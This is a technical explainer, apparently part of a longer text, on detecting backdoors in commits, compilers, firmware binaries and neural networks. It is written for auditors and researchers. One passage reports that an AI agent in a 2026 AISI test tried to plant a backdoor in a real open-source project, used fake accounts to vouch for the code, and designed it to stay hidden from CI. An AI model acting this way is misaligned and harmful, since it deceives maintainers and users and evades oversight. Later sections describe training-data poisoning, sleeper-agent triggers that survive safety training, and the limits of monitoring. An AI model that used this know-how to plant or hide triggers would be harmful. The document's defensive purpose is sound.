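Backdoors are so much rarer than harmless commits that even a false alarm rate of 0.2% would produce far more false alarms than true ones. If 1 commit in 100,000 contains a backdoor, Lily would raise about 200 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones for every 100,000 commits.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If b is the share of commits with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

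db / (db + f(1 − b)).

With b = 0.00001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.002, this comes to about 0.45%, or 1 alarm in 220. A system that rejected every flagged commit and suspended its author would almost always punish an innocent person. Holding a flagged commit until someone reads the report is much easier to justify. If each report took 10 minutes to read, the 200 false alarms in 100,000 commits would take about 33 hours.

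Kokkonis and colleagues call Lily reliable enough for automation because it wrongly blocks fewer than 1 commit in 500. That rate is a sensible measure of how often Lily interrupts developers, but it doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be real. Reviewers who have dismissed 200 alarms in a row may not look closely at the next. Running Lily repeatedly on the same commit could help reviewers decide which reports to read first. The seven harmless commits that ever raised an alarm did so in 17 of their 140 runs, whereas backdoored commits did so in about 90% of theirs.

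Releases have a higher false alarm rate than commits, but each release contains many commits. If a release contained 1,000 commits and each had the same independent 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a backdoor, about 1% of releases would contain one. In 1,000 releases, Lily would raise roughly 8 true alarms and 43 false ones, so about one alarm in six would be true. A distribution has good reason to investigate each alarm thoroughly.

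The same arithmetic applies when a run raises no alarm. With a 90% detection rate, such a run lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in a million. With the rough 29% estimate for ordinary coverage, the probability falls only to about 1 in 140,000.

Someone other than the author of the change should read the report. Core maintainers can often skip CI, so Kokkonis and colleagues propose that the platform hosting the repository run Lily as an independent service and notify everyone with a stake in the project. In the XZ case, an alarm sent only to the maintainers might have gone to the attacker.

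In July 2026, human review stopped an attack by an AI agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI models could solve hacking exercises, and had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. Citing the institute's technical report, The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that the code was meant to stay inactive in CI and that a person reading the change exposed it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), that person, a student in Texas, confirmed the suspicion by running the code in isolation, and the maintainer then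 closed the proposal. The student had become suspicious when two accounts, both run by the agent, insisted that the code was safe.

Nobody knows what share of commits is malicious, and agents that can write and promote malicious ones could raise it. If 1 in 1,000 commits were malicious, the same detection rates would give 90 true alarms for every 200 false ones.

### Checking that the tested code is what ships

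A clean result is of little use if the program users receive isn't the one that passed. An auditor can start by comparing the release package with the commit it supposedly came from. Any file that exists only in the package needs an explanation, and the auditor should rebuild generated files instead of trusting the supplied copies.

The auditor then has to connect the source to the binary. A signature shows who issued a file but not what went into it. In the SolarWinds attack, which Enyedi describes, malicious code entered the company's software updates before they went out with trusted signatures to about 18,000 organisations. A build record, or provenance, that follows the SLSA specification identifies the system that built the file, the instructions and settings used, and the exact dependencies. The auditor still has to trust the system that produced the record.

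Reproducible builds reduce the need for that trust. A build is reproducible if independent people who compile the same source in the same specified environment get bit-for-bit identical binaries. Developers first have to remove accidental differences, such as those caused by the compilation time or the order in which the computer lists files. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare the result with the official download. If someone altered the binary during the build or on the download server, the two won't match.

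Comparing reproducible builds can't reveal a backdoor in the source, because every build will include it. Two people who built the altered XZ package in the same way would have obtained the same backdoored library. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore recommend using reproducible builds alongside Lily, which looks for changes in behaviour whatever their origin.

All the builders may also be using the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the problem in a 1984 lecture. In his example, a compiler binary adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles the compiler's own source code, it adds both behaviours to the new compiler. The source of both programs can then be clean, and recompiling the compiler from that source doesn't remove the backdoor. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can make a program safe if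 the tools that process it are untrustworthy.

The argument extends to the rest of the build system. *Reflections on Trusting Docker* (Moriconi, Neergaard and colleagues, 2023) showed that even when the source is clean, an attacker can compromise CI systems that build software in containers (packaged working environments).

David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independent compiler to check the first. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its source code and T the independent compiler. Write A(s) for the binary that A produces when it compiles s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the auditor takes three steps:

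1. Compile s with A and check that A(s) is identical to A. This confirms that the build is repeatable.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = T(s). B usually differs from A in its bytes because the two compilers choose different machine instructions. But both should behave as s specifies.
3. Compile s with B and compare B(s) with A.

Let A be a compiler, s its source code, and B the compiler produced when a second compiler, T, compiles s. If A faithfully implements s, A and B are two versions of the same program and should produce the same output when they compile s, so B(s) = A(s) = A. If A contains hidden code that isn't in s, T should not add that code to B, and B should not add it to B(s), so B(s) will not match A.

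T can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as it compiles s correctly and doesn't add the same hidden code as A. To pass the check, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways, which is much harder if unconnected people wrote them. The check also requires that the compiler built from s produce the same output on every run, and that a second compiler can handle s. Not every language has a second compiler.

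A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a date stored in the binary, so the auditor has to find the cause before accusing anyone. A match shows that the compiler's binary corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read that source to find any backdoor written openly in it.

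## Reading code that testing does not reach

A test can reveal a backdoor only by satisfying its trigger, but the trigger check and the payload are always present in the code. In the altered sudo that Kokkonis and colleagues use as an example, the backdoor takes up two lines. The first compares the password with a fixed string, and the second overwrites the result of the real password check. Anyone who reads those lines can see the backdoor without guessing the password, and a longer password would not make it harder to spot.

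It is hard for an auditor to know where to read, because a server can have thousands of functions and the auditor often has only the binary. Compilation discards most function and variable names, and the compiler may merge functions or reorder instructions. A disassembler turns the bytes back into machine instructions. A decompiler produces an approximation of the source code, with meaningless names in place of the lost ones. Analysts often use IDA Pro, which is commercial, or Ghidra, which is free and comes from the American National Security Agency.

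The auditor also has to read the right files. The XZ attackers kept their code in a binary that the build process added. *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection* (2025) points out that analysing the library's source code would therefore not have found it.

### Ranking strings by the code they guard

A login routine with a hidden password contains code that runs only when the input matches one fixed string. Thomas, Chothia and Garcia (2017), in *Stringer*, used this to rank the strings in a binary by how much code each one guards. Their tool works in three steps:

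1. It finds the functions that compare strings. Their names are often missing, so Stringer looks for functions that receive at least two arguments, one of them fixed text, and whose result decides which way the program branches.
2. For every block of code, it lists the sequences of strings that an input must match to get there.
3. It gives each string a score for every block that depends on it, and adds up the scores.

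The score that a block contributes to a string is

w × ln(1 + c/d),

where w is the number of instructions in the block, c is the share of the listed sequences that contain the string, and d is the number of edges leading into the block. Suppose a block has 20 instructions and the program can reach it only by matching one string. Then c and d are both 1, and the string earns 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 points. If a second route led to the same block without the string, c would fall to ½ and d would rise to 2, and the string would earn only about 4.5.

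Thomas and colleagues ran Stringer on 2,451,532 binaries from 7,590 firmware images. Each binary took an average of 1.31 seconds, or about 37 days of computing in total. They then had to go through the reports themselves, looking for names of privileged accounts, such as "admin" and "root", and for functions that handled a familiar protocol, where an unknown command would stand out. They checked the promising cases by hand in IDA Pro.

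This turned up three sets of hard-coded credentials, two of them new (in a Q-See video recorder and a TRENDnet router) and one already public (in a Ray Sharp recorder). In the Q-See binary, the function with the hidden passwords ranked third out of 15,669, so a good ranking can save an auditor a lot of reading. The researchers read only the reports that their searches brought up, so finding three sets in 2.45 million binaries doesn't show that backdoors are rare. They also couldn't calculate a false alarm rate, because too few suitable backdoors were publicly known.

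Stringer doesn't use information about which code is privileged, so, as Thomas and Francillon note, it can't rank a string that opens an administrator's panel above one that opens a harmless feature. This may help explain why it found only 4 of the 17 backdoors in ROSARUM and left auditors long lists to inspect. It is also designed for text, so an auditor needs another method for numeric values such as the parser's eight bytes.

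### Solving for the input

Symbolic execution can work out which input leads to a given piece of code. It runs the program on unknowns instead of actual values. Take these two lines:

```
y = 3 * x + 5
if y == 26: run_hidden_code()
```

A symbolic run leaves x unknown instead of giving it a value as an ordinary run would, so after the first line y is 3x + 5. The condition on the second line could be true or false, so the run splits into two paths and records the constraint 3x + 5 = 26 on one and 3x + 5 ≠ 26 on the other. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then works out that x = 7 leads to the hidden code. A fuzzer that copied 26 from the comparison into the input would have failed, because the program changes x before comparing it.

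The method isn't feasible for a whole firmware image because there are too many paths. Thirty independent conditions in a row produce 2³⁰ paths, about a billion, and a loop can cause another split every time it repeats.

*Firmalice* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reduced the problem by working backwards from what an attacker would want. The analyst first writes a security policy naming something the device must never do for a user who hasn't logged in, such as printing a certain message, opening a certain file or writing to a certain area of memory. Firmalice finds the instructions that do this and traces back from them to the point where input enters the program. It keeps only the code that affects whether those instructions run, called a slice, and executes the slice symbolically.

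For each path that reaches the forbidden operation, Firmalice uses the solver to find how many inputs would work. A normal login compares the input with a username and password stored on the device. These aren't in the firmware, so the solver finds many possible values. In the paper's example, a second path requires the username "GO" and the password "ON". Only that input works, and anyone with a copy of the firmware can find it, so Firmalice reports a way around the login. Firmalice also accounts for information that the device reveals before login, such as a number from which an attacker could calculate the password.

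The researchers tried it on three devices:

| Device | What it must not do before login | Blocks of code | Blocks in the slice | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart electricity meter | Print "Access Granted" | 74,808 | 1,144 | 51 min | No bypass |
| Security camera | Send the label that accompanies its pictures | 10,354 | 212 | 31 min | Hard-coded login |
| Laser printer | Change its stored settings | 151,005 | 532 | 12 h | Special network packet |

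Firmalice analyzed the meter's firmware in under an hour and reported no backdoor. This surprised Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, because a security researcher had publicly described one, and they understood that an attacker could use it remotely. They assumed that Firmalice had missed it, so they analyzed the firmware by hand and tried the backdoor on a real meter, which took much longer. They found that the hard-coded credentials worked only for someone who had already logged in properly, and the researcher confirmed that they had misread the presentation.

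Still, people had already found the backdoors in the camera and the printer by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how well Firmalice would work on an unfamiliar device. Each device also needs its own policy, which is one reason the researchers tested only three. For the Q-See recorder, whose hidden passwords open a separate control panel, Thomas and Francillon observe that writing the right policy would take as much manual work as finding the backdoor.

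Like a fuzzer, the solver can't reverse a cryptographic hash, so it gets stuck on some of the same conditions. Obfuscation can also defeat this kind of analysis, although Shoshitaishvili and colleagues argue that finding it in firmware would itself be an excellent sign of malice.

### Comparing a program with its job

An auditor who knows what a program is for can look for abilities it shouldn't have. *HumIDIFy* (Thomas, Garcia and Chothia) automates part of this search. A classifier first uses a binary's text strings and the names of its library functions to guess what kind of service it provides. The classifier was right for 96.45% of the binaries in a separate test set. HumIDIFy then checks the binary against an expert-written profile for that service. One example profile allows a web server to read and write files and to use TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, but forbids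 outgoing connections and any use of UDP, another network protocol.

HumIDIFy flagged nine binaries in 50 randomly chosen firmware images. One was the Tenda web server, whose backdoor used UDP. Two others had an undocumented configuration interface that gave privileged access to anyone with a shell on the device. The researchers reported no backdoor in the other six, one of which was a web server that sent its logs over UDP. Nine reports are quick to check, but the classifier was confident about only 4,012 of the 15,507 binaries, and HumIDIFy didn't compare the rest with any profile. It also can't find a hidden password in a login routine, because login services normally accept passwords.

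Weasel, which Felix Schuster and Thorsten Holz presented in 2013, looks for code that testing does not reach. This dynamic framework runs the program to find out which code an analyst should read. It sends a server various protocol messages under a debugger and compares which code runs. Differences between a successful and a failed login point to the code that decides whether to grant access. Differences between commands point to the code that chooses a handler, the function that carries out a command. That code can also list handlers for commands that no test has sent.

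To use Weasel, the analyst has to know the protocol well enough to supply its messages. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues note that Weasel works only if the addresses of the handlers appear unaltered in memory. Schuster and Holz demonstrated it on known backdoors and on ones they had planted in programs such as ProFTPD and OpenSSH. Weasel would miss the Tenda backdoor because it watches only one source of input and the trigger arrives through another.

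Thomas and Francillon checked how far each of the four tools covers the four parts of a backdoor:

| Tool | Input source | Trigger | Payload | Privileged state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Firmalice | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| HumIDIFy | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Weasel | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

No tool covers any part completely, so an auditor has good reason to use more than one. One tool's output can also serve as another's input. For example, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues suggest using the login code that Weasel finds as a security policy for Firmalice, which would save the analyst some of the work of writing one.

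### Hidden conditions in Android apps

Researchers usually use the term "logic bomb" for harmful code in phone apps that waits for a certain date, place or message. TriggerScope, which Yanick Fratantonio and colleagues presented in 2016, uses symbolic execution to find checks on the time, the phone's location or incoming text messages. It reports a check if the condition is suspiciously narrow and guards a sensitive operation.

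Its developers reported very few false alarms. Jordan Samhi and Alexandre Bartel later rebuilt the tool and ran it on more than 500,000 apps. They lowered the false alarm rate to 0.3% only by removing about 90% of the sensitive operations from the tool's watch list. They concluded that the tool could help an analyst find malicious code faster, but that relying on it to detect every logic bomb might not be realistic.

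Difuzer, a 2022 tool by Samhi and colleagues, learns what ordinary conditions look like and reports abnormal ones. About 99% of its reports were the hidden sensitive operations it was designed to find, but only about 30% of those were logic bombs. Software can detect an abnormal condition much more reliably than it can determine whether the condition has a legitimate purpose.

### AI agents that read binaries

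Only people used to make that judgement. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (February 2026) reported how well AI agents could make it. The team, from the software company Quesma, worked with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains. They planted backdoors in open-source network programs, including the web server lighttpd and dnsmasq, which gives computers on a network their addresses. They then compiled the programs and removed the debugging information.

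In the benchmark, called BinaryAudit, an agent gets the binary and free tools such as Ghidra, but no source code. It has to decide whether there is a backdoor and, in most tasks, give the address of the function that contains it. The team made little effort to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled reverse engineer could spot them fairly easily. They also included some clean binaries to measure false alarms.

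The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the detection tasks. The models reported nonexistent problems on clean binaries 28% of the time. Quesma's later results table, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49% as well, with 17% false alarms. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms on its highest reasoning setting. Without that setting, it found 9%, so an auditor who tries an agent once on default settings may badly underestimate what it can do.

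A record of no false alarms is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Even if all 33 had been clean binaries, the true rate could be as high as about 9%, by the rule of three. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector needs a rate below 0.001%. If a detector catches 49% of backdoors and flags 17% of clean binaries, and 1 binary in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about one alarm in 350 will be genuine.

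Claude Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find the lighttpd backdoor, which ran commands from an undocumented field in a web request. It first searched the program and its 26 libraries for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each library used and noticed that one library could run shell commands. It traced this to a single function, decompiled it to see where the commands came from, and confirmed that the server called it. A human analyst might have done the same. The model was lucky, though, that the function's name, which mentioned checking a "debug header", had survived compilation.

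Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor in dnsmasq that Grabowski and colleagues considered embarrassingly obvious. The planted code ran the contents of a network packet as a shell command. The model found the right function and detected that it started a shell, but attributed this to dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It moved on to other functions without checking where the command came from.

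In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the model found the payload but missed the input source. A person could easily make the same mistake, because an innocent explanation was available and checking it took an extra step.

False alarms can come from invented evidence as well as bad judgement. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would execute any value a user supplied for a particular start-up option. In the source code, the server read the value as a number and never executed it.

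### Results with newer models

More recent tests show progress in understanding binaries, though they don't measure how well AI agents detect planted backdoors. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), last updated in August, uses 19 programs that experts wrote from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. The experts built 262 versions with different compiler settings and, in many cases, protections against analysis. For each version, six tasks test whether an AI agent understands what the program does.

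Of the five models with published results, GPT-5.6 Sol did best and Claude Opus 5 came second.

| Type of program | GPT-5.6 Sol: tasks completed, out of 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol: versions fully solved | Claude Opus 5: tasks completed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 5.00 | 83% | 4.67 |
| Network protocols | 4.42 | 66% | 3.00 |
| File compression | 4.16 | 44% | 1.61 |
| Games | 3.52 | 0% | 2.28 |
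| Malware | 2.06 | 8% | 0.31 |

The high scores for firmware are encouraging for anyone auditing routers or cameras, but they rest on only six versions. Protection made a large difference, and the most expensive attempts were mostly on protected programs that the agent never worked out. All the agents had the same professional tools and nearly all used a disassembler or decompiler, so Vals AI concludes that access to tools doesn't explain the gaps between models.

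Developers have released stronger models since August, so both benchmarks probably understate what agents could do in December 2026. On the published evidence, an agent is already useful for a first reading of an unprotected binary. But a clean report is weak evidence that the binary has no backdoor, because with 46% detection and no false alarms, it would only cut the probability of one roughly in half.

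### Passing leads between reading and fuzzing

Fuzzing and reading tend to fail on different code, so an auditor can use each to direct the other. The auditor can target the fuzzer at suspicious comparisons found by reading, and can read the code that the fuzzer never reaches.

If a decompiler shows that the parser compares part of its input with an eight-byte constant, the auditor can add the constant to the fuzzer's dictionary, a list of values to insert into test inputs. The fuzzer then only has to find the right position, and a 1,000-byte file has fewer than 1,000 to try. If the program transforms the input before comparing it, symbolic execution may find an input that produces the constant. Once the hidden code runs, ROSA or a comparison with a second parser can help show what it does.

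The coverage report may list hundreds of functions that never ran. The auditor can start with those that can launch a program, raise a user's rights or skip a password check. For each of these operations, the auditor should trace the data back to its source, which is the step the model left out in dnsmasq. HumIDIFy's profiles can also help set the order by picking out programs that can do things their job doesn't require.

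An AI agent can make the first pass through a long reading list if the auditor asks it for an input that demonstrates each finding, then runs that input in isolation. Starting the server with the option Gemini 3 Pro named would have exposed that false alarm almost immediately. If a demonstration fails, someone still has to read the function, because the agent may have found real hidden code but got the trigger wrong.

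## Testing a learned component for hidden triggers

An auditor can find the backdoor in the altered sudo by reading the code, because two lines contain it. A neural network's behaviour comes from its trained weights, and the code around them only carries out the arithmetic, so no line of code contains a backdoor learned in training. There is also no fixed string for Stringer to rank and no comparison for REDQUEEN to copy a value from.

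Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. A common type passes on zero whenever the sum is negative. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, 2a − 3b + 1) has an activation of 3 when a = 1 and b = 0. When a = 0 and b = 1, the sum is −2, so the activation is 0. The computer does the same multiplications and additions both times. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that the software for running a network may contain many branches, but that many of these depend on the size of the network's matrices (its tables of numbers), not on the input values. Different inputs therefore often run the same lines and take the same branches.

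This makes edge coverage almost useless. AFL++ would soon reach nearly every edge and then discard most new inputs, including one that contained the trigger. The coverage report would show no suspicious unexecuted lines. ROSA would also have little to compare, because a program that runs a chatbot makes mostly the same types of system calls whether the answer is sensible or harmful.

Guessing the trigger works no better here than it did for the eight-byte parser. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 112 trillion three-token sequences. Trying them all at 10,000 a second would take more than 350 years, and large models run far more slowly than that.

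### Planting a trigger with 250 documents

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, credit *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) with demonstrating how harmful backdoors in language models could be. The result that matters most to an auditor is in its subtitle, *Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*. A planted behaviour can survive the training that developers usually give a model before release to make it refuse harmful requests. This could happen if the safety training never includes the trigger, because the model would then never show the behaviour that the training is supposed to correct.

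An attacker may not need access to the developer's computers to plant a backdoor, because language models learn mostly from public web pages, which outsiders can write or alter. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The payload was gibberish, which the model was supposed to produce whenever it saw the trigger.

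The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output, or how unpredictable the text was, on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

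At those percentages, an auditor could learn little from reading a sample of the training data. If all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, someone picking at random from the smallest model's data would need to read about 86,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For the largest model, the figure would be about 1.9 million. Software can scan the whole collection, but it needs a rule for what to look for, and some payloads are less conspicuous than gibberish.

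Gibberish is also a fairly harmless payload. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during the first stage of training, before any task-specific training. The experiment doesn't show that 250 web documents could plant a more dangerous behaviour, or that the number would stay the same for models with many more than 13 billion parameters. In a separate test, the researchers resumed training an existing model and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

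They did test a more harmful payload during fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Here too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the amount of clean data. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. It would therefore have done well on a safety test that lacked the exact trigger, even if the tester had tried similar phrases.

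### Counting neurons instead of edges

Since edges reveal so little, researchers looked for something inside the network that does change with the input. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates strongly enough. If N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold that the tester chooses, then

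neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

Suppose a network has six neurons, and a test activates four of them above 0 but only one above 0.75. The test's coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

On three networks that recognise handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images reached between 57.7% and 83.6% of neurons, so the measure distinguishes between networks. But it can be far too easy to satisfy. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment on another digit classifier in which 25 randomly chosen images reached nearly 100% of neurons, so an auditor would learn nothing from the remaining inputs.

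TensorFuzz, the tool that Odena and Goodfellow built, keeps AFL's loop but replaces the edge map with the activations themselves. For each mutated input x, it records a list of activations a(x), often from the last layer or the one before it. It keeps x as a new seed if

‖a(x) − a(r)‖ > L for every seed r kept so far,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and L is a threshold. Without the threshold, almost every input would count as new, because activations are rarely identical. In practice, the tool uses a fast approximate search for the closest seed.

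Odena and Goodfellow tried TensorFuzz on a digit classifier with 98% accuracy that they had deliberately given a badly written calculation. No image in the standard dataset caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found some that did. The result is encouraging for finding rare faults, but a numerical error is as easy to recognise as a crash. To find a planted trigger, the tester would need a way to recognise harmful output, and partly correct triggers would have to change the network's activations enough for the fuzzer to keep them.

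### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

In *TensorFuzz* and *DeepXplore*, the tools found faults while seeking new activations, but this doesn't show that increasing coverage led them to the faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the search for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong, was probably responsible. These examples turned up throughout the space that the coverage measures divide into small regions, so a search aimed at them would succeed regardless of its coverage.

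In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage find more faults. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks that classified images or steered cars. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of faults found in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They warn against making coverage the goal of a test generator, though they don't call the measure useless.

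*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found clear differences in language models' neuron coverage between ordinary requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. A detector based on activations distinguished the two with 93.61% accuracy. This could help someone who has examples of the attack, but an auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have such examples.

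The most thorough test on language models is less favourable. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, compared seven coverage measures on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added two kinds of altered text to a set of ordinary inputs. The first kind made the model give a wrong answer, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". The second used similar misspellings that left the answer unchanged. If coverage responded to faults, the first kind should have raised it much more than the second.

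Coverage measures hardly distinguished harmful inputs from harmless ones. One measure that could plausibly help detect a trigger counts the neurons whose activations fall outside the range seen in training. In the type of model behind most chatbots, harmless misspellings raised this measure by 0.216 and harmful ones by 0.221. Across all the measures, real errors added only 0.32% coverage. Using coverage to guide the search produced about 3% to 5% more adversarial examples. Most of the measures were better at showing how varied a test set was, which can help an auditor notice when the tests all resemble each other.

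Neither study of language models tested planted triggers, so they give no direct evidence about how often coverage would lead auditors to one. Ren and colleagues' way of calculating coverage could also miss a trigger, because they averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the input. If a neuron had an activation of 10 on three trigger tokens in a 200-token text and 0 on the rest, its average would be only 0.15, which could easily fall below the threshold.

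### Triggers that use ordinary parts of the model

Neuron coverage also assumes that a trigger activates neurons that ordinary inputs do not. Lasnier and colleagues found evidence against this in the Gaperon models, whose developers included harmless backdoors for research. A particular sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German.

The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They used activation patching, which works as follows:

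1. Run the model on an English text followed by a fake trigger, and record how likely it is to continue in French.
2. Run it again, but replace one head's output with the average output that head gives when the real trigger is present.
3. Measure how much more likely the French continuation becomes. A large increase means that the head carries information about the trigger.

They then repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing English texts with French texts, to find the heads that normally carry information about language. The top ten heads in each list had three to six in common, depending on the model and the language. Lists chosen at random would have had almost none in common.

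A search for strange activations could therefore miss a trigger that works through heads the model also uses in normal operation. Lasnier and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest monitoring the parts of a model that control a known behaviour. But they tested only harmless language switching, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Disabling the shared heads clearly disrupted German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The method can also only explain a backdoor whose trigger is already known. Probes and trigger recovery, covered in the next section, are meant to work without that knowledge.

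### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An auditor who can't find the trigger might still be able to estimate how likely the harmful output is. If that probability is higher than accidents could explain, something in the model deserves investigation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. The tester specifies a distribution D of inputs, meaning a rule for drawing them at random, and a property C that an output either has or lacks. For a model M, the task is to estimate

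Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when the probability is too small for ordinary sampling. By the rule of three, a clean run of 65,536 samples shows only that the probability is probably below about 1 in 22,000. It can't distinguish one in a billion from zero.

One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare output more common and then corrects the estimate to compensate. Suppose a model misbehaves only when one particular word comes first, which happens in 1 of 50,000 random inputs. The tester draws inputs in which that word comes first half the time. This makes misbehaving inputs 25,000 times more common, so each one counts as only 1/25,000 of a case. Among 1,000 samples, about 500 misbehave. They add up to 500/25,000 = 0.02 cases, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate, 1 in 50,000.

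The tester doesn't know the trigger word, so Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods search for it. They calculate how the model's score for the rare output would change if a different token stood at each position, and favour tokens that raise the score. One method treats each position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together. Both methods still have to find inputs that cause the output.

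The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need any input that produces the rare output. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on n ordinary inputs and splits each input's activations just before the output into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, giving n² artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the rare output.

Suppose each part is a single number, and the rare output appears when the two numbers add up to at least 8. Four inputs give the pairs (0, 2), (4, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 4). Their sums are 2, 6, 2 and 6, so none produces the output. Pairing each first number with each second number gives 16 combinations, and only one of them, 4 + 4, reaches 8. The estimated probability is therefore 1/16. This estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently. In these four pairs, a 0 or 4 in one part always comes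 with a 2 in the other, so the true probability might be zero.

### Results on small models

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a model giving a chosen token the highest score as the next word. They chose tokens for which this event had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs. Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

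That ranking depends partly on the scoring. Wu and Hilton's penalty is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Since several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring, using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an auditor wouldn't have those probabilities, and propose a penalty that stays finite at zero.

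Another proposed method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine steps with a probability of 1/10 each. The method starts with many sets of activations, discards those furthest from producing the rare output, copies and varies the rest, and repeats until some produce it. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survived each step.

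On the same small models, the new method did best for one and four layers and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition for two layers, as long as the penalty treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor may prefer that bias, since an overestimate leads to more investigation and an underestimate could cause the auditor to miss a backdoor. Importance sampling often failed to find any input that caused the rarest outputs, so it returned an estimate of zero.

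### From rare tokens to hidden triggers

Wu and Hilton suggest using such estimates to test for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, as the Volkswagen software did. The tester would choose a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real one at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic. The tester would have to define "catastrophic" strictly enough that a clean model could never meet the definition by accident.

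The low probability of a trigger is a serious obstacle. If the tester draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 48,262, the chance that a given three-token trigger appears at a given position is about 1 in 112 trillion. That is over 100,000 times rarer than the rarest event in either study, and longer triggers are rarer still. If the estimate for ordinary text is slightly too high, the error could completely hide a backdoor's contribution.

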